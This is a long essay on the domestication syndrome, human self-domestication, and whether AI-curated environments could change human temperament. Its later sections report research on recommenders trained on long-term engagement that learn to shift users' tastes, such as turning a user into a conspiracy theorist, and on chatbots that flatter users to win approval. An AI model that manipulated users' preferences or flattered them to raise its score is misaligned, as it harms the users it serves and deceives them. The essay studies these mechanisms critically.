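Floppy ears and white patches inspired the hypothesis, so a better test is to predict a change that nobody has looked for. Lesch and Fitch (2024) made such a prediction in *The domestication of the larynx*. Neural crest cells form parts of the vocal folds and nearly all of the thyroid cartilage, the shield at the front of the larynx, so the hypothesis implies that domestic mammals should have an altered larynx.

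A year later, *The domestication of the wolf larynx* (Hansen, Grunstra et al., 2025) compared scans of 7 wolves, 13 dogs with ordinary snouts and 8 French bulldogs, using 108 points marked on each larynx. The bulldogs were included to show how extreme breeding for a flat face affects the airway, so the relevant comparison here is between the wolves and the ordinary dogs. The ordinary dogs' larynges were about 8% smaller than the wolves' and somewhat different in shape, with shorter vocal folds.

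Hansen and colleagues conclude that their results support the hypothesis, but the support is modest. Their analysis did not account for body size, and smaller animals normally have smaller larynges. Relative to larynx size, the difference in vocal folds was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.064). Four of the wolf larynges came from dead animals, while all the dogs were alive, and vocal folds measured longer in the dead specimens. The dogs also had a narrower cricoid, the ring of cartilage below the thyroid cartilage, but recent studies tracing cells through development indicate that the cricoid does not come from the neural crest.

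The prediction was also looser than it appears. Lesch and Fitch were prepared to count a change in either direction as support, because an excess of neural crest cells can stunt the larynx too. They suggest examining the Siberian foxes next, which would be a fairer test because the tame and unselected lines share ancestors and living conditions.

### Whether there is a syndrome to explain

The neural crest hypothesis has little to explain if domestic animals don't share a set of traits. Belyaev's fox experiment is the most famous evidence that they do, and Lord and colleagues challenged it by tracing where the foxes came from. Fur traders had repeatedly failed to breed wild foxes, which rarely mated in captivity and often ate their young. On Prince Edward Island, Canada, Robert Oulton and Charles Dalton gave their foxes large enclosures with hollow logs for dens, and had a working farm by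 1887. Dalton bred for jet-black fur and Oulton for white barring. In 1928 a promoter supplied 65 pairs of foxes to start a Russian fur industry. Geneticists examined DNA inherited through the mothers of 24 foxes from Belyaev's experiment and found that all of it was of Canadian origin.

Decades before Belyaev selected foxes for tameness, Canadian farm foxes were already unusually friendly. Some had white patches, at least one adult had a floppy ear, and records from 1913 and 1922 suggest a longer breeding season. Belyaev's foxes had also passed through several small founding groups, so chance alone could have made an unusual coat much more common in one line than in another.

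Lord and colleagues then set three conditions for any trait that selection for tameness supposedly causes. The trait must appear or spread quickly when selection starts, it must be more common in the selected population, and the tamest individuals in that population must be the most likely to have it. They could not find one species that met all three. For many traits nobody had collected the data, so this does not disprove that selection for tameness causes them. The syndrome was also poorly defined, and no trait appeared in every one of ten published descriptions.

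The anthropologist Melinda Zeder replied in *Straw Foxes* (2020) that finding the syndrome in farmed foxes is hardly evidence against its existence, according to Gleeson and Wilson's summary in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023). Lesch and Fitch add that the Russian team always compared its tame foxes with unselected foxes from the same stock, so the history of that stock can't explain the differences between the two groups.

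Zeder defends the syndrome as a description of domestic animals, but the reply leaves open whether selection for tameness produced it. The comparison with unselected foxes is a stronger answer, though it doesn't rule out chance. An experimenter who expects tame foxes to have white patches may also score a fox with patches as tamer.

Dominic Wright and the other two members of Johnsson's team took a middle position in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They thought the three conditions were too strict, because a trait can be typical of domestic animals whatever caused it. Under their looser definition, a few traits still qualify, because nearly all domestic animals differ from their wild relatives in behaviour, body size, brain size and colour.

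Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* (2020) that even this core rests on poor comparisons. Researchers had compared the brains of domestic horses with those of Przewalski's horses, which descend from early domestic horses and so aren't truly wild. They had compared alpacas with guanacos, although alpacas descend from vicuñas. The wild sheep in one study had separated from the ancestors of farm sheep more than a million years ago. Tameness is the only trait that all domestic animals certainly share, because people don't call an animal domestic unless it is tame.

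### Shared traits without a shared cause

Johnsson and colleagues argue that even if the small core is real, it doesn't need a common genetic cause. A gene can take part in many processes without any single variant disrupting all of them. The neural crest hypothesis requires variants that change several domestic traits together, and hardly anyone has found such variants.

Their best evidence comes from crossing wild and domestic chickens. In the second generation, the same genes seemed to control several domestic traits, because the traits mapped to the same places in the genome. After more generations of crossing had broken up the chromosomes, the traits mapped to different genes that lie near one another. Mapping in the Siberian rats likewise found only weak links between domestic traits. So traits can change together for dozens of generations in a breeding experiment just because their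 genes are close together.

Wilkins and colleagues defended their hypothesis in 2021 by describing results that would refute it. One would be that domestic animals have no fewer neural crest cells than wild ones. Researchers could test this by counting the cells in embryos, as the 2014 article had proposed doing in chickens. Johnsson and colleagues noted in 2021 that no such study had appeared, and suspected that it is harder to do than it sounds.

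### Changed mating, food and stress

Gleeson and Wilson accept that domestic animals tend to change in similar ways, but think that similar living conditions are enough to explain it. They name four pressures that domestication changes:

- Males no longer win mates by fighting, so large bodies, horns and an aggressive temper lose much of their value.
- Females choose from fewer males, or have no choice at all, so showy colours and calls matter less.
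- Food is reliable and predators are rare, so females can breed more often and in more seasons.
- Captivity frightens mothers, and frightened mothers lose their young, so females that stay calm leave more offspring.

On this account, neural crest cells appear to be involved only because they build so many of the parts that matter in reproduction, from antlers to stress glands. The theory also explains why species differ, since horns should shrink where males fight with them and colours should change where males compete by colour.

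The main evidence is a 1929 study in which Helen King and Henry Donaldson bred wild-caught rats in captivity for 25 generations without trying to tame them. Only 6 of the 20 wild females bred. Almost none would suckle their pups, so the researchers gave some litters to albino laboratory rats to raise. Early generations ran wildly about their cages and gnawed the wire. Later generations lost their fear of people, and eventually every captive-born female was fertile. New coat colours and a stub-tailed form also appeared.

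These rats show that a population can become tame without anyone choosing tame animals to breed. Selection for tameness may still have occurred, because captivity itself selects against fear if frightened females fail to raise young. The new coat colours are also weak evidence for any particular selection pressure, because a colony with so few founding mothers soon becomes inbred, and inbreeding brings out rare colours that were hidden in the wild population.

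Lesch and Fitch also suggest that selection for tameness may itself change reproduction, so the two explanations can both be true. They claim that only the neural crest hypothesis predicts a changed larynx, but this is doubtful because Gleeson and Wilson list vocal signals among the male features that domestication should alter. Gleeson and Wilson's theory is hard to refute because it involves four pressures that affect each sex and species differently, and they concede that it will be more complicated to test.

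### Predicting the side effects of docility

If the neural crest hypothesis is right, any mammal population that became genetically less fearful or less aggressive should also have slightly shorter faces, smaller teeth and more variable colouring. Biologists could then use those features to look for past selection on temperament. If the hypothesis is wrong, each trait needs its own explanation. A shorter face might result from softer food or less fighting between males, and would not by itself be evidence of a change in temperament. For now, Johnsson and colleagues have the stronger argument, which is against the hypothesis. They warn that any universal mechanism of domestication is "currently not ready for export to other disciplines", including the study of human evolution.

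The stress response is a partial exception. Low fear and a weak hormonal reaction to threat are nearly the same trait measured in two ways, so selecting for one should change the other, whether or not the other traits in the syndrome are linked.

In people, such side effects would arise only through birth rates, and they would be small if selection were weak. In the earlier example, parents are 0.1 SD less fearful than their generation, and fearfulness has a heritability of 0.4. An equally heritable trait with a genetic correlation of 0.3 with fearfulness would change by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.012 SD, per generation.

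Temperament can also change as a side effect of selection on another trait. If a dating app's matches led taller people to have more children, and some of the genetic variants that make people tall also made them less fearful, the next generation would be slightly less fearful, even though the app never measured fear.

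## Selection without a breeder: city animals and humans

The designers of that dating app would not have meant to make people less fearful, and animal breeders often change a breed without meaning to. Charles Darwin called it unconscious selection when people keep the animals they value most and kill the others "without a thought for altering the breed". A farmer who gets rid of any dog that bites the children only wants a safe yard. But if the neighbours do the same and the tendency to bite is partly heritable, the local dogs will become gentler over the generations.

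Animals can evolve to be less afraid of people without anyone choosing which ones breed. A wolf that bolts whenever it smells a human gets less food from a rubbish heap than a wolf that stays and eats, so it may raise fewer pups. Many researchers think dogs began to evolve this way, long before anyone bred them on purpose.

### What counts as domestication

Researchers disagree about whether to call this domestication. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, compared about fifty published definitions and found nine conditions that scholars attach to the word, such as human intention, ownership, and benefit to people. They keep only two, heritability and change across a population, and define domestication as any heritable change in a population's traits that results from interactions with humans.

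Domestication requires heritable change, so taming an animal does not domesticate it. A wolf pup that people raise by hand may be tame, but its pups will not inherit the tameness. Likewise, an AI companion that made a generation of children more anxious would not have domesticated them unless the change became heritable.

In other respects the definition is very broad. It covers mice that live in houses, weeds that have evolved to look like crops, and game animals that have evolved smaller horns because hunters shoot the ones with the biggest. Spengler and colleagues accept that it also covers humans.

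The biologist Michael Purugganan would object to this broad definition because he limits domestication to partnerships in which one species protects, feeds and controls another and takes food or other resources from it, as people do with cattle and some ants do with fungi. On this view, weeds, rats and humans are not domesticated. Archaeologists who think early farmers bred plants and animals deliberately would also object, as would anyone who thinks a word that covers both dogs and peppered moths is too vague to be useful. Spengler and colleagues reply that the breadth is an advantage because it shows how much of life on Earth humans are changing.

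The broad definition has another drawback for studying temperament, because a species can meet it without any change in behaviour. Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, defines domestication as a reduction in a species' tendency towards reactive aggression, meaning hot-tempered aggression in response to threat or frustration. A moth that evolves darker wings in a sooty city meets the broad definition but not Wrangham's. Researchers therefore have to measure temperament directly to learn whether city life makes animals calmer.

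### Raccoons and house mice in cities

City raccoons eat a lot of rubbish, and a raccoon that tolerates people will probably get more of it. In *Tracking domestication signals across populations of North American raccoons*, Apostolov, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore predicted that city raccoons would have shorter snouts, a trait in the disputed domestication syndrome.

The team started with 105,722 photographs from iNaturalist, a website where the public records wildlife. To avoid counting the same raccoon twice, they kept one photograph per contributor, which left 19,495. Only 249 of these showed a raccoon's head in profile clearly enough to measure, 211 from urban counties and 38 from rural ones. The photographs had no reliable scale, so the team measured the snout as a proportion of the distance from nose to ear.

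The main analysis used only the 172 photographs taken from 2020 to 2024, because there were too few rural ones from earlier years. Urban snouts were 3.56% shorter than rural ones, relative to the head. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the whole model, including climate and latitude, explained less than 5% of the variation in snout length.

Climate is a possible confounder, because snouts were also shorter in warmer places. In the model, living in an urban county made about as much difference to snout length as living three climate zones warmer, where winter lows are about 30°F (17°C) milder. The urban difference remained after the researchers adjusted for climate, but the adjustment depends on a few dozen rural animals at most. The model also left out age, sex and diet.

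In *Body Size and Cranial Shape Differentiation in Urban and Rural House Mice*, Kupchella, Kort and Phifer-Rixey (2026) trapped and measured mice in and around New York, Philadelphia and Richmond, Virginia. They kept only one mouse from each site to avoid including close relatives. Adjusted for body length, city mice averaged 14.4 grams and country mice 16.1 grams, a difference of about 11%. City mice also had shorter thigh bones.

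Scans of 72 skulls showed that city mice had skulls that were taller but shorter from front to back, with shorter faces. Most of this followed from their size, since smaller mammals tend to have relatively shorter faces. Skull size explained about 13% of the variation in shape, and living in a city explained a further 2%. The space for the brain was no smaller than expected for the size of the skull.

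Body size makes the raccoon result harder to interpret. City raccoons might have shorter snouts only because they are smaller than country ones, and a photograph without a scale can't show a difference in size.

Kupchella and colleagues think random genetic drift is unlikely to have produced similar differences in all three regions. But they can't tell how much of the difference is genetic and how much comes from the conditions the mice grew up in. City mice eat more animal protein and live in warmer places, and if such conditions affect growth, they could make mice smaller in every city without any genetic change. The researchers also can't entirely rule out that they caught younger mice in the cities.

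Neither study tested how the animals react to people or looked for genetic differences behind the traits it measured. A better test would be to raise the young of city and country animals in the same conditions, ideally swapping newborns between mothers as the Siberian team did with foxes, and see which ones flee from a person. Mice are poorly suited to this comparison because they have lived around people for thousands of years, in barns as well as in cities.

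Studies that follow one population over time avoid some of these problems. Apostolov and colleagues cite a study of wild mice in a Swiss barn, where white patches and shorter heads became more common over several generations. That is more like the fox experiment, but the study covered a single barn, and many of its mice were probably related.

### Did humans domesticate themselves?

Darwin thought it was a mistake to call humans domesticated because nobody had ever controlled their breeding for long. According to *Human Social Evolution*, the anthropologist Franz Boas later pointed out that people share several traits with domestic animals, including short faces and the lack of a breeding season. Boas suggested that softer food and a more protected life had caused these traits.

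In its modern version, self-domestication means selection against aggression within a species, without an outside breeder. Brian Hare, who tested whether tame foxes follow a pointing hand, argues that selection in late human evolution favoured friendliness towards members of one's own group. Hare and colleagues have proposed several reasons. Women may have preferred gentler men, who helped more with children. As populations grew, people who tolerated strangers and shared food may have done better than those who fought them.

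Hare's main comparison is with bonobos, which are less aggressive than chimpanzees, their closest relatives. The two species split between about 0.9 and 2.1 million years ago, when some of their common ancestors crossed the Congo River. Probably no gorillas lived on the bonobos' side to compete for food, so bonobos could live in larger, more stable groups. Females could then band together against aggressive males, and those males had fewer young. Bonobos also have shorter faces and smaller teeth than chimpanzees. The explanation fits how bonobos behave today, but Wrangham acknowledges that nobody has found a way to test it.

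Wrangham proposes that humans became less hot-tempered because weaker men banded together to kill bullies. In most primates that live in groups with several males, the strongest fighter takes the best food and has the most offspring. Once people could talk well enough to plan, weaker men could secretly agree to kill such a man and ambush him when he could not fight back, at little risk to themselves. Anthropologists have recorded executions among mobile hunter-gatherers on every inhabited continent, and domineering men are common victims. If hot-tempered men died before having many children, reactive aggression would become rarer over the generations, but planned aggression would not, because the killers relied on it.

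In Wrangham (2019), *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, the main objection to selection for friendliness is that being unpopular may not put a bully at a disadvantage. A man who could beat everyone else could take the food that friendlier people had gathered and force himself on women who would not have chosen him. Friendliness would be an advantage only after something had stopped men like him.

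Chimpanzees also kill members of their own groups, so Wrangham has to explain why they did not become gentler too. He reviewed 13 severe attacks on adult males and found little sign of planning. The attacks tended to start from contests for rank, and some attackers were hurt. In every case, the male who held the top rank afterwards had led the attack. Group attacks among chimpanzees therefore seem to help bullies more than they restrain them.

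### How many executions it would take

The breeder's equation gives a rough idea of how often these killings would have had to happen. Suppose that reactive aggression has a heritability of 0.4, and that in every generation the community kills one man in a hundred before he has children. If these men are on average 2 SD more aggressive than other men, average aggression among the surviving men falls by 0.02 SD. The women's average stays the same, so S for both sexes together is −0.01 SD, and R is −0.004 SD. At that rate, average aggression would fall by one SD in 250 generations, or about 7,000 years.

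Wrangham thinks self-domestication has been going on for at least 12,000 generations. Over that time, killing one man in 5,000 would have been almost enough to produce the same change. The executions could therefore have been very rare, as long as aggressive men did not have more children than other men in the meantime. By Wrangham's own account, they had more children before the executions began. Nobody knows how the two effects balanced, because nobody knows how often ancient people executed bullies. The practice disappeared among hunter-gatherers before anthropologists could record much about it.

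### Faces, fights and genes

The oldest fossils that researchers assign to our species come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco and are about 315,000 years old. They have shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brow ridges than earlier humans. Later human skulls became lighter still, and the differences between men's and women's bones shrank. Archaeologists use some of the same changes to decide whether an ancient animal was domestic. Wrangham adds that men with narrow faces today tend to be less reactively aggressive.

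Changes in the face are evidence about temperament only if selection for a calmer temperament alters the face. The fox skulls give little support for that, and the neural crest hypothesis remains unproven. *Human Social Evolution* points out that changes in diet, climate or mating preferences could also have altered the face. Wrangham concedes that the features might be separate adaptations unrelated to aggression.

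Comparisons of behaviour are more direct. In one study, fights between two individuals were a hundred to a thousand times rarer among humans than among chimpanzees or bonobos. But humans separated from the other apes millions of years before the supposed self-domestication, so the difference could be much older. As Wrangham points out, the useful comparison is with earlier humans, but researchers can't observe how often they fought.

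Injuries offer a partial substitute. Wrangham cites Beier and colleagues, who compared fossils of our species with those of Neanderthals, a closely related group that lacked our shorter face and smaller brow ridges. About 5% of each had head injuries, although Neanderthals tended to be injured and die at younger ages. If modern humans were much less prone to fights, one might expect them to have fewer injuries. However, the comparison involved only 21 injured individuals, and hunting accidents can look like wounds from fights. Modern humans also have lighter skulls, which may have broken more easily. The result is weak evidence against the hypothesis, and Wrangham calls the direct evidence inconclusive.

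The best genetic evidence for the self-domestication hypothesis comes from a gene called BAZ1B, which affects how neural crest cells form and move through the embryo. Zanella and colleagues found in 2019 that lower activity of this gene reduces the activity of other genes these cells need. Modern humans differ from Neanderthals and Denisovans, another extinct group, in the DNA that controls BAZ1B. Wrangham concludes that neural crest cells form and migrate more slowly in our species, as the hypothesis predicts.

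BAZ1B may help explain how human faces became smaller, but not why evolution favoured the change. Large mutations that affect the gene alter both the face and the nervous system. The differences between modern humans and Neanderthals are subtler, so selection could have changed the face without changing temperament.

*Human Social Evolution* describes another comparison, between 742 genes affected by recent selection in humans and 691 affected in dogs, cats, horses and cattle. The two lists had 41 genes in common. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, so two unrelated lists of those lengths would share about 26 by chance. Only five of the 41 were shared with more than one domestic species.

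### Self-control as an alternative

In *Human Social Evolution*, Shilton, Breski, Dor and Jablonka argue that selection favoured emotional control. In their view, humans became better at suppressing anger, expressing it or building it up, depending on the situation and the group's rules, rather than simply becoming less prone to it. This would explain why people can sit calmly among strangers and also commit massacres.

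The paper compares human societies with wolf packs more than with dogs. Wolves hunt together and help raise each other's pups, while dogs depend mostly on humans and their waste for food. Early humans likewise depended on one another, and no other species looked after them. Selection for self-control would also fit the growth of the human brain over most of our evolution. In a study of 36 species of birds and mammals, those with larger brains tended to have more self-control.

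Hare suggested that greater self-control helped make humans less aggressive. In 2019, Wrangham objected that self-control alone would not have removed the bullies, because a dominant male with excellent self-control could still gain by attacking anyone who threatened his rank. This is a good objection to self-control as the original cause, but it does not show that human anger itself became weaker, since a furious man who holds back looks much like one who was never angry.

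The two explanations lead to different predictions about a society that starts to reward violence. If people merely control their anger, the society could become violent within a few years, without any genetic change. If selection has weakened the anger itself, people should be harder to provoke into hot-tempered fights. But planned violence could still increase, since Wrangham does not claim that selection reduced it. Wars and massacres can't settle the dispute by themselves, because they involve both kinds of aggression.

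### Population density and marriage

The archaeologist Grant McCall suggests that population density was the cause. In *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition* (2025), he analysed records of hunter-gatherer societies, excluding those that lived mainly by fishing. In the main model, which covered 85 societies, each additional person per square kilometre was associated with a 74% fall in the predicted share of polygamous marriages. Men in denser populations also married at ages closer to women's.

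McCall thinks chance matters more in small, scattered groups. A band of 25 people can easily end up with many more women than men, or the reverse. A woman may join an existing marriage when men are scarce, and young men wait to marry when women are. Where other bands live nearby, people can move to find a partner. McCall suggests that as populations grew, more men could marry without competing violently for wives, so aggression brought fewer reproductive benefits.

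McCall also criticises theories that depend on language or weapons. Neanderthals made tools much like those of early modern humans and may have had language, yet they kept their heavy brow ridges. Human faces kept becoming more lightly built until the past few thousand years, long after people could talk and throw spears. Rising population density might explain this later change.

But McCall's data concern marriage in recent societies and do not show that less aggressive men had more surviving children. McCall admits that estimates of ancient population sizes are mostly speculative. Wrangham notes that genetic data suggest the human population shrank between about 200,000 and 50,000 years ago, when it should have grown according to the density account. Among wild monkeys and apes, denser populations are not generally more tolerant. McCall addresses this by arguing that human hunter-gatherers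 differ from other primates because of how they find mates.

### Did human brains shrink?

Many domestic animals have smaller brains than their wild relatives, so supporters of the self-domestication hypothesis often mention that human brains seem to have shrunk too. *Human Social Evolution* gives a reduction of about 10% over the past 10,000 years, but other researchers dispute that there was any. In 2021, DeSilva and colleagues dated a fall in brain size to about 3,000 years ago. Villmoare and Grabowski reanalysed the data a year later and found no such fall. The question is hard to settle partly because ancient skulls are scarce and come from different places, so a change in the populations sampled can look like a change in brain size.

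Even if brains did shrink, the timing would fit poorly with Wrangham's theory, which dates the start of self-domestication about 300,000 years earlier. Human bodies became smaller in the same period, and smaller bodies usually have smaller brains, as in the city mice. A smaller human brain would also be weak evidence about temperament, because selection for tameness did not shrink the foxes' brains.

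### The eugenic history

Before the Second World War, some scientists and politicians treated domestication as a form of decay. One was Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian zoologist who joined the Nazi Party in 1938 and later shared a Nobel Prize for research on animal behaviour. In 1940 he argued that civilisation was causing people to degenerate as domestic animals had, and supported racial policies to remove people he considered degenerate. Other writers praised domestication and ranked societies by how civilised they thought them.

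This history is a reason to be careful about what the evidence compares. The fossils show differences between species and changes over tens of thousands of years, so they give no grounds for ranking living peoples as more or less domesticated. The link between narrow faces and aggression is an average and can't be used to predict whether a particular man is dangerous. Claims that AI is "domesticating" its users need the same care, because the word can be a way of calling people weak or stupid. Naming a specific trait, such as fearfulness, and measuring it is clearer.

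### How far the human case goes

Smith (2026), in *Why Anthropologists Should Study Dogs*, notes that critics say the self-domestication hypothesis lacks evidence and clarity, but that it makes testable predictions. The competing theories all involve social life selecting for temperament. Their agreement is not independent evidence, though, because each theory assumes that human temperament changed genetically and tries to explain why.

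Evidence is stronger that human customs can select for genes affecting digestion. Smith notes that people in farming societies tend to carry more copies of a gene for digesting starch, and that some dairying societies evolved the ability to digest milk as adults. Nobody planned either change. Spengler and colleagues are more sceptical, accepting only the starch gene as a clear case, and researchers still debate exactly why extra copies of that gene were an advantage.

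A social environment could therefore plausibly select for temperament in humans without anyone intending it, but the human evidence does not prove that this has happened. The wild rats that King and Donaldson bred in captivity are better evidence for the general principle, because researchers watched them become tame even though no one chose tame parents. Ancient DNA may eventually provide a more direct test of selection on human temperament than skulls can.

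If humans did become less aggressive through selection, the change probably took hundreds or thousands of generations. McCall's theory of how this happened is the closest parallel to the dating app, because it requires only that people's surroundings affect who finds a partner and when.

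## What AI-run environments reward in people

A dating app sorts people when it gives some of them more chances to find a partner than others, even if nobody's temperament changes. A feed that leaves a calm teenager irritable changes her. In the Price equation, the first effect falls under the term for sorting and the second under the term for change in transmission.

One system can both sort people and alter them. Suppose a video app sorts two teenagers by showing the angry one's clips to a million people and the mild one's clips to fifty. If the mild teenager notices and starts shouting at the camera, the app has altered that teenager too. Counting angry videos would not distinguish sorting from altering, because the number would rise either way.

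### What screening software can sort

Software that screens job applications scores documents, so it sorts people by temperament only as far as their documents reflect it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the score has a correlation of 0.1 with conscientiousness and that an employer interviews the top 20% of applicants. The interviewees' scores would average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants, and their conscientiousness about 0.14. Conscientious people would therefore have a slight advantage each time they applied. This would change the population only if getting the job affected how many children people had or how many others copied them.

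Even a weak link of this kind may not last once applicants learn what the software rewards. Heylighen discusses the general problem in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which is that a measure becomes less reliable the more people use it as a target. Teachers teach to important exams, and scientists whose careers depend on how many papers they publish split their results into more papers.

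Screening by language models could follow the same pattern. If a model favoured prose in the style of language models, applicants who used a chatbot to write would gain, whatever their temperament. That advantage would disappear once nearly everyone did so. People might keep the habit of letting a chatbot write for them, but then the software would have changed people's behaviour more than it selected for temperament.

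AI screening could still be more consistent than human screening. Recruiters differ in taste, so an applicant who seems too quiet to one may suit the next. If thousands of employers buy the same software, they may all reject the same people. Selection has more effect when it always favours the same trait than when it varies between employers.

### How a recommender can gain by changing its users

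A recommender is a program that chooses which post or video a person sees next. A simple one estimates what the person is most likely to click now. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend towards training recommenders on long-term engagement, usually by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries many courses of action, and training makes it more likely to repeat the ones that led to the highest total score.

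The score might be a user's clicks over 100 rounds of recommendations. In an invented example, a user with broad tastes clicks 0.6 times a round when the recommender serves those tastes, for a total of 60 clicks. The recommender could instead spend the first ten rounds on a narrow kind of video that the user likes less, at 0.5 clicks a round. If this narrows the user's tastes and raises the rate to 0.8 clicks a round for the remaining ninety rounds, the total is 5 + 72, or 77 clicks. The second strategy is one click behind after ten rounds, level after fifteen and ahead from then on.

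During training, the program tries both courses on many users. The second brings in more clicks, so training makes it more common, even if nobody intends this and the program has no concept of taste. Narrow tastes can raise the score because they are easier to predict, so the recommender shows fewer videos the user ignores. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2022 paper, had argued in 2019 that a system built to satisfy people's future preferences would gain by making those preferences easier to satisfy.

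Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the argument in a general form. Let θₜ be the user's state of mind at round t, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let aₜ be what the system does in that round. In simplified form, a recommender trained on clicks as they happen maximises

U = Σ R(aₜ, θₜ)

where R is the user's response and Σ adds up all the rounds. The system can raise U by choosing items that suit the user's present state of mind. It can also raise U by moving the user into a state of mind that responds more strongly.

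Their main example is a man called Bob who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first one scores −100 with him but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. After three rounds the total is +100, and it keeps growing. A system that plans at least three rounds ahead will therefore always convert Bob.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for users with two possible states of mind, where the change from one to the other is permanent. If the average response per round after the change is higher than the best average available without it, every optimal strategy changes the user over a long enough period. In the click example, these averages are 0.8 and 0.6, and "long enough" means more than fifteen rounds.

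Making the system plan over a shorter period would protect Bob, but a system that plans only one round ahead will keep choosing clickbait, because clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust only later. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid this problem.

Engineers could also change what counts as success. If they score a system by the user's original preferences, it will keep a conspiracy theorist believing his theories, even if he begins to doubt them. The incentive to change a user's opinion is even stronger if they score the system by the opinion he ends up with. Chatbots may flatter people for a similar reason, because companies train them on people's judgements of finished answers, and flattery or an authoritative tone can win approval. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals and found that each could either encourage unwanted influence or make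 a system so cautious that, in many of their examples, its best option was to do nothing.

### Preference shifts in simulated users

The 2022 paper tested the idea on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. Each user's taste was an angle on a circle, and everyone started near 130 degrees. The researchers made users choose less randomly when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could score higher with users whose tastes moved there. In each round, users also shifted towards tastes they expected the recommendations to satisfy.

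The team trained a short-sighted recommender and a long-term one. It also trained a long-term recommender that lost points for showing items that would not have suited users' earlier or undisturbed tastes. To estimate undisturbed tastes, the team gave users random recommendations. The table shows how well each recommender's choices scored by three standards:

| Recommender | By users' tastes at the time | By their starting tastes | By their undisturbed tastes |
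|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its choices would have been worthless to users with their original tastes. It pushed users' tastes towards a single point. The short-sighted recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly. Users who received random recommendations drifted in the opposite direction, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have underestimated the long-term recommender's effect. The penalty prevented most of the shift but reduced engagement by 30%.

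Carroll and colleagues chose this set-up so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. The simulation shows that the mechanism works if some tastes are more profitable than others and users adapt to what they see. It can't show how often both conditions hold on a real platform or how large the shifts would be, which have to be measured in experiments on people.

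The argument also leaves open which tastes users end up with. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a taste may be profitable because there is plenty of content to satisfy it, or because people with strong preferences engage more than people with mild ones. If a recommender pushed each user towards the nearest profitable taste, it might make half its users angrier and half calmer, and the population's average might not move. That would be polarisation, and would count as value drift only if one side gained more than the other.

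### Brooks's predictions

In a 2024 paper in *The Quarterly Review of Biology*, which he summarises in Live Science, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks considers how AI might affect humans over many generations. He treats AI as part of the environment in which humans evolve, rather like another species. Biologists call a relationship between species mutualism if both benefit and parasitism if one lives at the other's expense. Brooks suggests that social media began as a mutualism, because it helped people stay in touch, and became parasitic when it took up time that users needed for sleep and for one another.

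Brooks makes three main predictions, and describes them as speculation:

- If AI stores more of what people once had to remember, human brains may become smaller. This would make childbirth safer, and people would still be able to do remarkable things as long as they had access to the AI.
- If platforms capture attention by stoking anger and envy, and this affects who survives and has children, people may evolve to resist social media or to stay calm when a post is meant to enrage them.
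- If AI companions become common, people may evolve to be warier of anyone they meet through a screen. Or they may become more solitary because they feel less lonely without human company.

The prediction about brains starts from the claim that human brains have already shrunk in recent millennia because writing and shared knowledge reduced the need for memory. Researchers dispute whether they shrank at all. *Pan-Evo*, a 2024 paper on the evolution of information, likewise suggests that AI could lead to selection against brain functions that people no longer need, since large brains use a lot of energy. But it estimates that the change could take thousands of generations, or at least 50,000 years. The estimate assumes that gene variants for small brains are mostly rare and recessive, meaning they affect only people who inherit two copies. If many common variants each have a small effect,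 the speed would depend mainly on how many more children people with smaller brains had.

The prediction about anger is more relevant to temperament, and it shows how sorting and altering can work against each other. A feed of infuriating posts might make its users more irritable during their lives. If the most irritable users also had fewer children, each generation would inherit a slightly calmer disposition than the last. People could then become angrier even while selection favoured calmness.

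### Does the pressure point towards tameness?

The fox breeders rewarded only a calm, friendly response to people, whereas AI curation has no single standard. A feed that ranks posts by replies may give the widest audience to whoever starts the most arguments, which would reward reactive aggression. An assistant that gives in whenever someone insists may teach users that impatience works. A tutor that praises careful checking might reward caution, while a dating app might favour people bold enough to send the first message.

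These examples are guesses about what particular designs might do, and a company can change a design within weeks. A feed that rewards arguments this year may hide them next year. Researchers would have to measure whether the rewards favour one disposition on balance, and whether they still do after many redesigns.

Comfort with AI itself would be a closer parallel to tameness, because the foxes became tame towards people but still snarled at one another. Someone who trusts an AI tutor, confides in an AI companion and lets a chatbot write job applications may benefit more from them than someone who finds them unpleasant. If that advantage lasted, people might become more comfortable with AI without becoming gentler or more timid towards one another. A general test of aggression could miss this change, just as tonic immobility failed to distinguish the fearful junglefowl from the calm ones.

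### Is AI the domesticated party?

People also choose which AI systems are kept. Developers discard models that users dislike and build new ones from those that did well. This looks more like breeding than anything a feed does to its users, so on this view people are domesticating AI rather than the other way around.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich argue that whether AI becomes dangerous depends partly on whether it evolves by natural selection, which is ruthlessly competitive and tends to produce selfish creatures. Human planning guides AI development, so even fierce competition between companies may not favour selfish machines. But Boudry and Friederich see a grave danger if AI systems "go feral", that is, compete and reproduce without human supervision.

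Heylighen is also sceptical that AI will try to dominate people, for a different reason. Living things must maintain themselves or die, and natural selection has given them drives that help them do so. A language model has no such need. It takes its goals from its users and absorbs values from the human writing it learns from. Heylighen therefore thinks it has no motive of its own to compete with people for power or resources.

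Both arguments concern what AI might want, but AI could change people without wanting anything. Wolves, for example, may have become tamer by feeding at human rubbish heaps, without anyone intending it. Domestication can also change the breeder, as the evolution of milk digestion in some dairying societies suggests. An AI system that companies have selected for pleasing its users could have an especially strong effect on them, since people spend more time with things they like.

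### A model in which both sides evolve

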